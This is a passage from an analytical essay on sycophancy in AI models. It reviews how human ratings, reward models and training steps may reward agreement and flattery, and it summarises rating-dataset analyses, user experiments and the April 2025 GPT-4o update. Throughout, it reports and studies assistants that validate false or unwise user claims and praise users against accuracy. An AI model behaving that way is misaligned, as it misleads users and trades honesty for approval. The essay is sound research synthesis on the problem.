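Almost evenly split ratings can therefore produce a very lopsided assistant. The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, and also on how often the assistant agreed before training. At a strength of 1, the assistant would agree 55% of the time, just as often as raters chose the agreeing response. With the earlier, weaker penalty, an assistant that agreed with the claim only once in 1,000 answers before training would agree about 5% of the time afterwards.

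These numbers are illustrative. The calculation assumes that every rater adds the same bonus and follows the logistic formula, that the reward model recovers their scores perfectly, and that training finds the optimum. In practice, reward models learn from limited data, and training only approximates the optimum.

Real assistants also have far more than two responses to choose from, so counting raters' choices can be misleading. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 10% of the time in the tenth. They favour agreement in most pairs, yet the average score difference is slightly negative, so light training would make the assistant agree less. Under strong training, the few highest-scoring responses matter most. If a few agreeing responses are persuasive enough to outscore every correction, agreement can increase even though agreeing responses score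 lower on average.

### Four predictions

The research in earlier sections suggests when the bonus for agreement should be large:

1. Asking raters how satisfied they are should reward praise more than asking how accurate a response is, since self-views hardly affected people's satisfaction with feedback but did affect their judgments of its accuracy.
2. Users who rate replies to their own messages should favour agreement more than hired raters who judge replies to other people, because hired raters have less at stake.
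3. Pooled ratings should outvote people with negative self-views.
4. A profile of the user should let an assistant match each person's self-view.

Shapira and colleagues also make the second prediction, but partly for a different reason. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to think that a response agreeing with it is correct, whereas a stranger may know it is wrong. They call this a conjecture and have not tested it. Even if users favour agreement more than strangers do, that alone won't show whether they were protecting their self-image or just judging the response by their mistaken belief.

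The third prediction follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose 70% of raters think well of themselves and add 0.8 to the score of a reply that praises them, while the other 30% add 0.8 to the score of a critical reply. If the replies are otherwise equally good, raters will choose the praise about 58% of the time. A reward model that can't tell the two groups apart would score the praise 0.31 higher, and an assistant trained on it with the same penalty as before would praise everyone more than 99% of the time. The minority's real preference for criticism may be weaker than this example assumes, because people with negative self-views often enjoy praise too.

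This result changes if the reward model's input includes a profile showing whether the writer doubts her talent. The model can then learn to score criticism higher for a writer who does and praise higher for a confident one, so both would hear what they already believe.

### Early evidence from raters' choices

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer agreement, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a set of ratings that Anthropic collected from paid workers. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the workers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

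No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. If agreement raised that chance from 50% to 56%, its bonus would be about 0.24, much smaller than the 0.8 in the worked example. The wrong answer in that example would then win 41% of comparisons, and training would almost eliminate it. A bonus of 0.24 could still determine which answer wins when the answers are similar in quality or when raters can't judge their quality.

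Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when raters have trouble judging. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them. Crowd-workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, chose between a correction with an explanation and a very persuasive response that agreed with the user. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They were judging replies to someone else, so the experiment doesn't show how a user who had stated the misconception would have chosen.

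The researchers ran a similar test on the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant. It scored the agreeing response above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. But when the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher. Even for the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing response higher only 45% of the time. Much of the agreeing response's advantage over a bare correction therefore came from being fuller and better written.

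### Warmth in requests for advice

Many requests for advice have no correct answer to check a response against. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead measured how far a response protects the user's *face*, the self-image she wants to maintain in a conversation. They compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for advice from three collections of ratings. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to suggest only ways of coping with it.

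The assistants that Cheng and colleagues tested did all four things more often than human advisers. For example, the assistants accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses, compared with 60% for humans. If raters didn't favour responses that accepted the framing, their choices can't easily explain why the assistants accept it so often.

The preference for emotional validation may be harmless. *FIGS* (2026) points out that Cheng's validation score counts any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. In one of its comparisons, the validation score flagged both replies, and only the framing score differed between them. Raters may therefore have been rewarding kindness rather than sycophancy. A later version of Cheng's research covered four datasets and, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found only small differences between preferred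 and rejected responses.

### Three collections of ratings compared

The most detailed comparison is from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in October 2026. They took up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model then rated each response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing. The margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

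| Dataset | Raters | Preferred the more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred the less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Preferred responses were also less likely to contradict a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively, so some of the preference for agreement is a preference for accuracy.

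The next table gives the margin for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is warranted. They think this undermines the broad explanation that human feedback teaches assistants to flatter. They add that rewarding agreement with valid claims could still teach an assistant that agreement in general earns a reward.

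Their most direct measure is whether a response agreed when it should have corrected the user. Preferred responses did this only 2.3 points more often than the alternatives in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These margins are small partly because in 80% to 87% of comparisons, both responses agreed inappropriately or neither did. Such comparisons can't show whether raters reward inappropriate agreement.

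When only one of the two responses agreed inappropriately, raters chose that response about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena figure happens to match the worked example, in which training turned a 55% preference into 98% agreement. Real training on these data wouldn't necessarily have that effect, because the figure averages over thousands of different requests and the responses also differed in other ways. Still, the example means that a 2-point margin is too large to dismiss.

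The automated grader adds uncertainty. The margins were also positive in all three datasets when two other language models did the grading, but the three models often graded individual responses differently. The original grader flagged 42% of responses as inappropriate agreement, compared with 31% and 32% for the others. Some margins for particular kinds of claim may also be imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. If the +23.4 margin came from only slightly more than 100 comparisons, the true margin could be about 13 points higher or lower.

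### What the comparisons show about the predictions

The comparison between Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF is the best place to look for a difference between users and hired raters, and it shows no clear difference overall. The margin is 2 points larger for HH-RLHF's paid workers, but when Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded the responses, it was 3.1 points larger for Chatbot Arena's users. Excluding ties, both groups chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time.

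Some detailed results do fit the prediction. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, website users favoured agreement by 23.4 points and paid workers by only 3.4. Such claims often concern the user's own conflicts, where people have most reason to want support. Website users' preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while paid workers' preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Paid workers may become more careful when bad advice could do harm, while worried users may want more reassurance.

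These comparisons can't establish that being the user caused the difference. Chatbot Arena had more invalid claims and many more users who signalled that they didn't want disagreement. It also usually compared responses from two different assistants, which could differ in many ways besides agreement. Paid workers may have been more accountable than anonymous voters. A better experiment would show the same pairs of responses to the person who wrote the message and to a stranger, and ask both the same question.

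Community Alignment shows that annotators don't always prefer agreement. Its annotators slightly favoured less agreeable responses to invalid moral claims, and favoured them by 7.7 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a more value-sensitive task may have led annotators to judge differently. But the countries, messages and instructions all differed from those in the other datasets, so it isn't possible to tell which difference mattered.

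None of the three datasets tests the prediction about question wording, because the researchers didn't ask the same people about both satisfaction and accuracy. The datasets also don't test whether other raters outvote people with negative self-views when ratings are pooled, because the researchers had no measure of what raters thought of themselves. The 7.7-point preference for challenging unsupported self-beliefs could come from raters who wanted the assistant to comfort self-critical users or from raters who wanted it to correct boastful ones, since the published figure combines the two.

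### What happens when the assistant has a profile

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the prediction about profiles with an experiment instead of analysing old ratings. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each message designed to get an assistant to agree with a doubtful or harmful claim. Fourteen models answered the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person.

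A matching profile placed directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. All 14 models became more agreeable, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase didn't come merely from adding a description of a person.

The effect shrank when a long, unrelated conversation about science, mathematics and coding separated the profile from the message. Inappropriate agreement was then only 2.42 points higher than with no added text. A long personal conversation without a profile raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the conversation was someone else's.

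These results fit the idea that assistants use information about a user to agree with her. They don't show that an assistant will agree with a user's negative view of herself, because the researchers combined claims about facts, morals, the user's work, the user herself and AI. The researchers also built many messages around a feature of the user's profile, such as a profession that seemed to give her authority. A model might therefore have wrongly treated the profile as evidence that she was right.

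An experimenter could directly test how a writer's self-view affects an assistant's feedback by submitting the same story with two profiles of her that differ only in whether she thinks she is talented. If the assistant criticised the story more when the profile said she doubted her talent, it would be matching her self-view; if it praised the story more, it would be reassuring her. Both responses could count as sycophancy.

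### Sycophancy that doesn't come from human raters

Automated judges can reward agreement even though they have no self-image to protect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with instructions that emphasised one of the values or favoured its opposite.

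By the end of training, the models whose judges emphasised the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of their responses, compared with 36.9% for the others. Near the start, the gap was 0.3 percentage points. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause this problem. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant instruction can make the problem worse, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

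Reward models can also favour agreement on questions of fact. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

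Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing with a false claim by just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the worked example, a reduction of 0.2 would keep the assistant agreeing half the time, as it did at the start. The developer would need a reliable way to detect both agreement and false claims.

Much sycophancy may already be present before any of this training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models at each stage of development, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on preference data raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four, by 3.6 points on average, and left one unchanged.

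Much larger increases often came earlier, when developers trained the models on examples of good answers. At that stage, scores on Cheng's measure of social sycophancy rose from 41–53% to about 75–84%, though some of this increase may be ordinary warmth, given how that measure works. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, and some kinds increased during that training.

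Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than raters' preferences. That is plausible, but the two may not be fully separate. Developers often take example answers from existing models, and if earlier ratings taught those models to agree, raters' preference for agreement could enter through the examples. Conversely, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up sycophantic agreement from the model that generated its preference data, even when the data's content is neutral. An assistant's sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about what human raters wanted.

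### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

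OpenAI says the updated model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Validating someone's doubts gives them confirming feedback without praising them.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

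A small increase in the weight given to a useful signal, such as thumbs ratings, could make an assistant flatter users much more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.9 higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest reply leads by 0.06. At 30%, the flattering reply leads by 0.06. With the penalty from the worked example and an even starting mix of honest and flattering replies, that change would raise the share of flattering replies from 23% to 77%.

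The thumbs data also fit two of the predictions. Pressing a thumbs-up is closer to reporting satisfaction than to checking accuracy, and the person pressing it is usually the one whose ideas or feelings the response concerned. That person also presses it before seeing how the advice turns out. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

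The episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. OpenAI's explanation, which it called an early assessment, gives no results for versions of the model with only some of the changes. To measure this, the company would have to train the same model with and without the thumbs data.

OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as the ratings. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour, even when users seemed to like the model.

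OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of personalities. Users would choose how the assistant behaves instead of leaving it to infer what they want to hear, as with the profiles in Bhattacharjee's experiment. Some might choose a blunt assistant, but others could choose the flattery that the company had just removed.

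## Experiments that test the predictions on users of AI assistants

Experiments can reveal more than collections of ratings about why people prefer an assistant, because researchers can randomly assign people one that agrees with them or one that doesn't, then ask what they liked about it.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) suggests that sycophantic assistants appeal to self-enhancement, just as human flatterers do. The paper takes this explanation from research on people and doesn't test it on users of AI assistants.

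### Feeling understood

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues ran five experiments for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important four kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI system. In another, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either an agreeing or a neutral assistant and rated the support they received.

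| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from someone close than from AI (d) | How much higher they rated the agreeing assistant than the neutral one (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

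The difference in esteem support is partly a check that the experiment worked, since the researchers had told the agreeing assistant to validate people. With about 195 people in each group, the true difference in information support could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.27. It is clearly smaller than the difference in esteem support, so people who liked being agreed with didn't simply give the assistant high marks for everything.

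In the experiment with three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% of the 500 participants most wanted to continue with the agreeing one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Judging by the test statistic, one of the other two got about 25% of the choices and the other about 20%. People who chose the agreeing chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

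"It understood me" could mean at least three things:

- **Self-enhancement.** A chatbot that takes the user's side implies that she is a sensible person, and "it understood me" is a more comfortable way to put this than "it flattered me".
- **Self-verification.** The chatbot may have seemed to see the user as she sees herself. The participant in Swann's research who chose a critic because the critic "seems to know more about me" gave almost the same reason.
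- **Agreement about the facts.** Someone who retells my quarrel from my point of view will seem to have understood it, whatever I think of myself.

Most people think well of themselves, so the first two explanations usually predict the same choice. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their results didn't depend on how agreeable participants were, how strong their social ties were or how much they already trusted AI, but none of these measures self-view. People with positive and negative self-views could therefore have had opposite preferences that didn't show in the overall result. Suppose that 70% of participants had positive self-views and 62% of them chose the agreeing chatbot, while only 37% of the others did. The total would be 54.5%, which is almost exactly what the researchers found, but about the same total could also arise if self-views made no difference.

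In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, many of them about something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering. Compared with a neutral assistant, one that agreed with users narrowed the gap between their inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the AI by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of this effect, and increased certainty didn't help to explain it. That counts against the idea that people come back because agreement makes them surer of their opinions. But the same people rated both how understood they felt and how inclined they were to ask the AI, so anyone who liked the assistant for some other reason may have given higher ratings on both.

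The researchers also measured whether three weeks of agreement inflated people's opinions of themselves. Participants didn't rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person (d = 0.06). They rated themselves slightly more favourably compared with people they knew (d = 0.11), but this could be due to chance. As Sedikides and Gregg's analogy of the empty plate implies, the result doesn't show whether people wanted to think better of themselves. If they did, the assistant doesn't seem to have helped much.

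### Agreement about who was in the wrong

Myra Cheng and colleagues released *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in October 2025 with two experiments, and *Science* published it in March 2026 with a third. In two of the three experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, for example in a dispute with a friend. They then read a reply that either supported their actions or matched the Reddit verdict. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat.

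Participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and after the live chats they were about 13% more willing to return to the assistant if it had agreed with them. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

The comparison can't show that people are drawn to agreement, because the alternative assistant told people they were wrong instead of staying neutral. The 9% to 15% difference could come from people liking agreement, disliking criticism or some of each. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as tacit approval. Ibrahim's experiments do include a neutral assistant, so they are better evidence that agreement itself has some appeal.

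On a seven-point scale, agreement raised the rated quality of replies by 0.64 and 0.90 points when people imagined the conflict, and by 0.46 points when the conflict was real. If people mainly want to protect their self-image, the increase should have been larger for real conflicts, where the conduct was their own. These estimates are too uncertain to show that agreement matters less in real conflicts, and the imagined conflicts came with a fixed written reply, while the live chats about real conflicts varied. Still, the results are weak evidence against the prediction that users judging replies to their own messages will favour agreement more than people with nothing at stake.

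Participants often described the agreeing assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Vanity could explain this, but as the earlier calculation showed, people can also reasonably trust a source more when it agrees with them, unless they suspect that it would agree with anyone.

### Whether people want more agreement than they already get

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one model. They left one with its default behaviour, told another to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and told the other two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions and then rated it on five-point scales.

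The table shows the versions' human ratings and their results on a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The ratings for the sycophantic versions come from subtracting the differences that Naveed and Fain report.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with default | Satisfaction, compared with default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
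| Default | 59.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

People disliked the accuracy-first version, but they didn't like the sycophantic versions any more than the default. If a little agreement pleases people, it is unclear why more of it didn't please them more.

The default may already have been agreeable enough. On one set of survey questions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, while an even-handed model would do so about half the time. Satisfaction ratings also had little room to rise, since the default already scored 4.41 out of 5.

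The sample may also have been too small to detect a small gain from extra sycophancy. Each version had only about 50 people, and the reported differences have margins of error of about 0.25 to 0.3 points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 points, though it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the accuracy-first version's deficit.

A much larger experiment makes the small sample a less likely explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann, whose 1,500 participants used chatbots to help with decisions, also compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one. If anything, people liked the more sycophantic one less, though the differences were small. The researchers stress that this shows only that people don't want more sycophancy than they already get, not that they dislike it. They note that we would expect this result if AI companies had already tuned their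 models to the level users prefer.

People may also distrust an assistant that validates them too much. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people conflicts at work or in private life, with replies at five levels from critical to gushing. Trust in the assistant and its perceived competence rose as the replies became more validating, then fell when validation became excessive. However, the more supportive replies were also more effusive, so people may have distrusted the gushing rather than the agreement.

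The first and last explanations fit together well. If approval rises with agreement, levels off and then falls, and the default model is already near the peak, then making it agree less will lower approval and making it agree more won't raise it. This seems to me the most likely reading of the evidence so far, though I'm guessing that the default is near the peak, and only for one model in one kind of conversation.

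The approval ratings are also weak evidence of whether the assistant helped. In Naveed and Fain's experiment on writing emails, people who got feedback from the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with about 9 for the default. But the final emails were about equally good in all four groups. The tasks may have been too easy for better feedback to matter, since most people can already write a complaint about a noisy neighbour.

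### Separating warmth from agreement

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed. The accuracy-first version disagreed more often, but it may also have sounded colder, and people might have accepted the same objections from a friendlier assistant. The distinction matters to developers, who could fix a cold tone without making the assistant less accurate.

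Ibrahim and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by giving all their assistants the same instructions about tone. But they made the neutral assistant by having a second model remove any validating language from its replies. This could have removed sympathy ("that sounds exhausting") as well as agreement ("you were right"), so the neutral assistant may still have been less kind than the others.

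In one of Cheng's experiments, 804 people each read a reply that either agreed or disagreed with them, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement raised people's ratings of the reply's quality and their willingness to return, while style had no reliable effect on either. This suggests that a friendly tone does little to make people mind disagreement less.

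Style did affect one result, the amount by which agreement increased people's belief in the assistant's integrity. If the researchers coded the neutral style as their baseline, agreement raised this belief by 0.61 points with the neutral style and by about 0.04 with the warm one.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found something similar in the experiment on friendliness and trust mentioned in the section on recognised flattery. In that experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an assistant that either changed its position to agree with them or kept giving both sides, and was either full of compliments or neutral in tone. The table shows how authentic people thought the assistant was, on a seven-point scale.

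| Tone | Came round to the user's opinion | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement helped only the neutral assistant. This result and Cheng's only just reached statistical significance, so each is weak evidence alone, but they are consistent with each other. Sun and Wang's participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the two versions 4.97 and 4.81 for how complimentary they were. A stronger contrast might have produced a larger effect.

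Agreement also had an effect that didn't depend on how authentic the assistant seemed. People felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws when the assistant changed its opinion to match theirs (2.09 against 2.75 on a combined measure). Psychologists call this irritation and fault-finding *reactance*, and attribute it to people's dislike of having someone steer what they think. Reactance may be another reason people prefer agreement, unrelated to self-image. A person might resent a lecture on self-driving cars even if she didn't think highly of her own judgment.

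Tone seems to matter more for how criticism feels. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) gave about 137 people, judging by the reported statistics, critical feedback on their writing with a high or low overall evaluation. Some also got a summary in which an AI had reworded the criticism positively. The summary improved people's feelings by 0.82 points, nearly three-quarters of the 1.12-point improvement from a higher overall evaluation. People who got the summary also felt more capable of revising, even when the overall evaluation was low.

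But everyone lost some confidence in their writing after the criticism, with or without the summary. Positive rewording can also change the content. "The middle has room to move faster" is kinder than "the middle drags", but it makes the problem sound smaller.

### What people say they want

Surveys suggest very different preferences than people's choices of chatbots do. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49% of respondents mentioned truthfulness, the most common answer. Another 22% mentioned politeness, and 18% objected to AI that was biased or tried to influence their opinions. Nobody asked for help with self-respect or for social recognition.

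The two results are compatible, and they come from different people, so they don't show that people say they want the truth and then choose flattery. If 49% of people want truthfulness above all, many people like them could be among the 45% of Ibrahim's participants who didn't choose the agreeing chatbot. The survey question was also about AI in general, and someone who wants the right answer about a tax form may want something else after an argument with her mother.

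Testing whether people's ratings contradict their stated priorities requires data on both from the same people. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used existing data on 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. People who said they valued a quality tended to favour models that others considered strong on it. But their stated priorities didn't predict whether they favoured responses that scored higher on text-based measures of that quality. People seem to know roughly what they want, but not which features of a response will lead them to rate it highly.

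Cheng's participants thought the agreeing assistant was honest, so they could have chosen it and sincerely said that they valued honesty. Each of them had seen only one assistant. Ibrahim's participants tried all three, and those who chose the challenging chatbot singled it out as the most objective. Seeing the alternatives may help people recognise sycophancy, although most of Ibrahim's participants still chose the sycophantic chatbot.

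People can also say they distrust an assistant and go on using it. In *Flattering to Deceive*, 16 people used a sycophantic model throughout the task and followed its answers. Fifteen of them said afterwards that the answers were neither reliable nor accurate, even though, unlike other participants, they had no way to look up the correct ones. Twelve blamed the model's tendency to agree with them. One of the few who liked it said "it was nice to make me believe in my answer". Their continued use is weaker evidence of a preference, since they may just have wanted to finish the task.

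### Users who think badly of themselves

The decisive test of self-verification would be to measure whether users with negative self-views prefer an assistant that confirms those views. No published experiment seems to have done this, although one could exist in clinical research on therapy chatbots.

The closest evidence comes from what users say. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied an AI tool for cognitive reframing, a therapy technique in which people restate a negative thought more constructively. Users judged the restated version partly by whether it sounded like them, fitted their values and seemed attainable. The researchers attribute this to self-verification, but Gregg's objection applies here too, because people would also reject a version that didn't sound like them if they merely found it unbelievable. The tool also didn't offer to confirm the negative thought, so users couldn't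 choose that.

In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), LGBTQ+ people disagreed about agreeable chatbots. One called them "too pro-me", while others valued the affirmation, often because they had few people to turn to. One transgender participant said that affirming material about being a trans man was hard to find and that some of what existed was hostile. This person wanted support for a self-view that other people attack. That sounds like self-verification, but self-enhancement explains it equally well because the support was also favourable.

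The existing experiments can't easily fill the gap, because researchers haven't had to decide what it means to agree with a self-critical user. Cheng and colleagues, for example, count it as sycophancy when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you", although the reply contradicts the user. Ibrahim's sycophantic assistant had to agree with users' views and also support the users, and it couldn't fully do both for a user who thought she was a bad friend. It probably reassured such users, in which case it would have contradicted the people for whom self-verification theory makes a distinctive prediction.

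A better experiment could recruit writers who are convinced that they have talent or that they lack it. Each would submit a story that independent editors had judged average, so that both praise and criticism would be defensible. One assistant would praise the story and another would criticise it in the same tone. The writers would then say how much they enjoyed each reply, how accurate they thought it was and which assistant they wanted to continue with.

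Using an assistant would also help separate Swann's two reasons for self-verification, because a writer has less reason to fear disappointing a chatbot than an admiring editor. The researchers could tell half of the writers that the replies came from human editors. If the self-doubting writers chose the critic only when they thought it was human, they would more likely be trying to avoid letting someone down. If they chose the critic either way, they would be looking for coherence or for feedback they could believe, and the accuracy ratings would help distinguish between the two. The researchers should also ask whether anyone worried about letting the chatbot down, because some people probably would.
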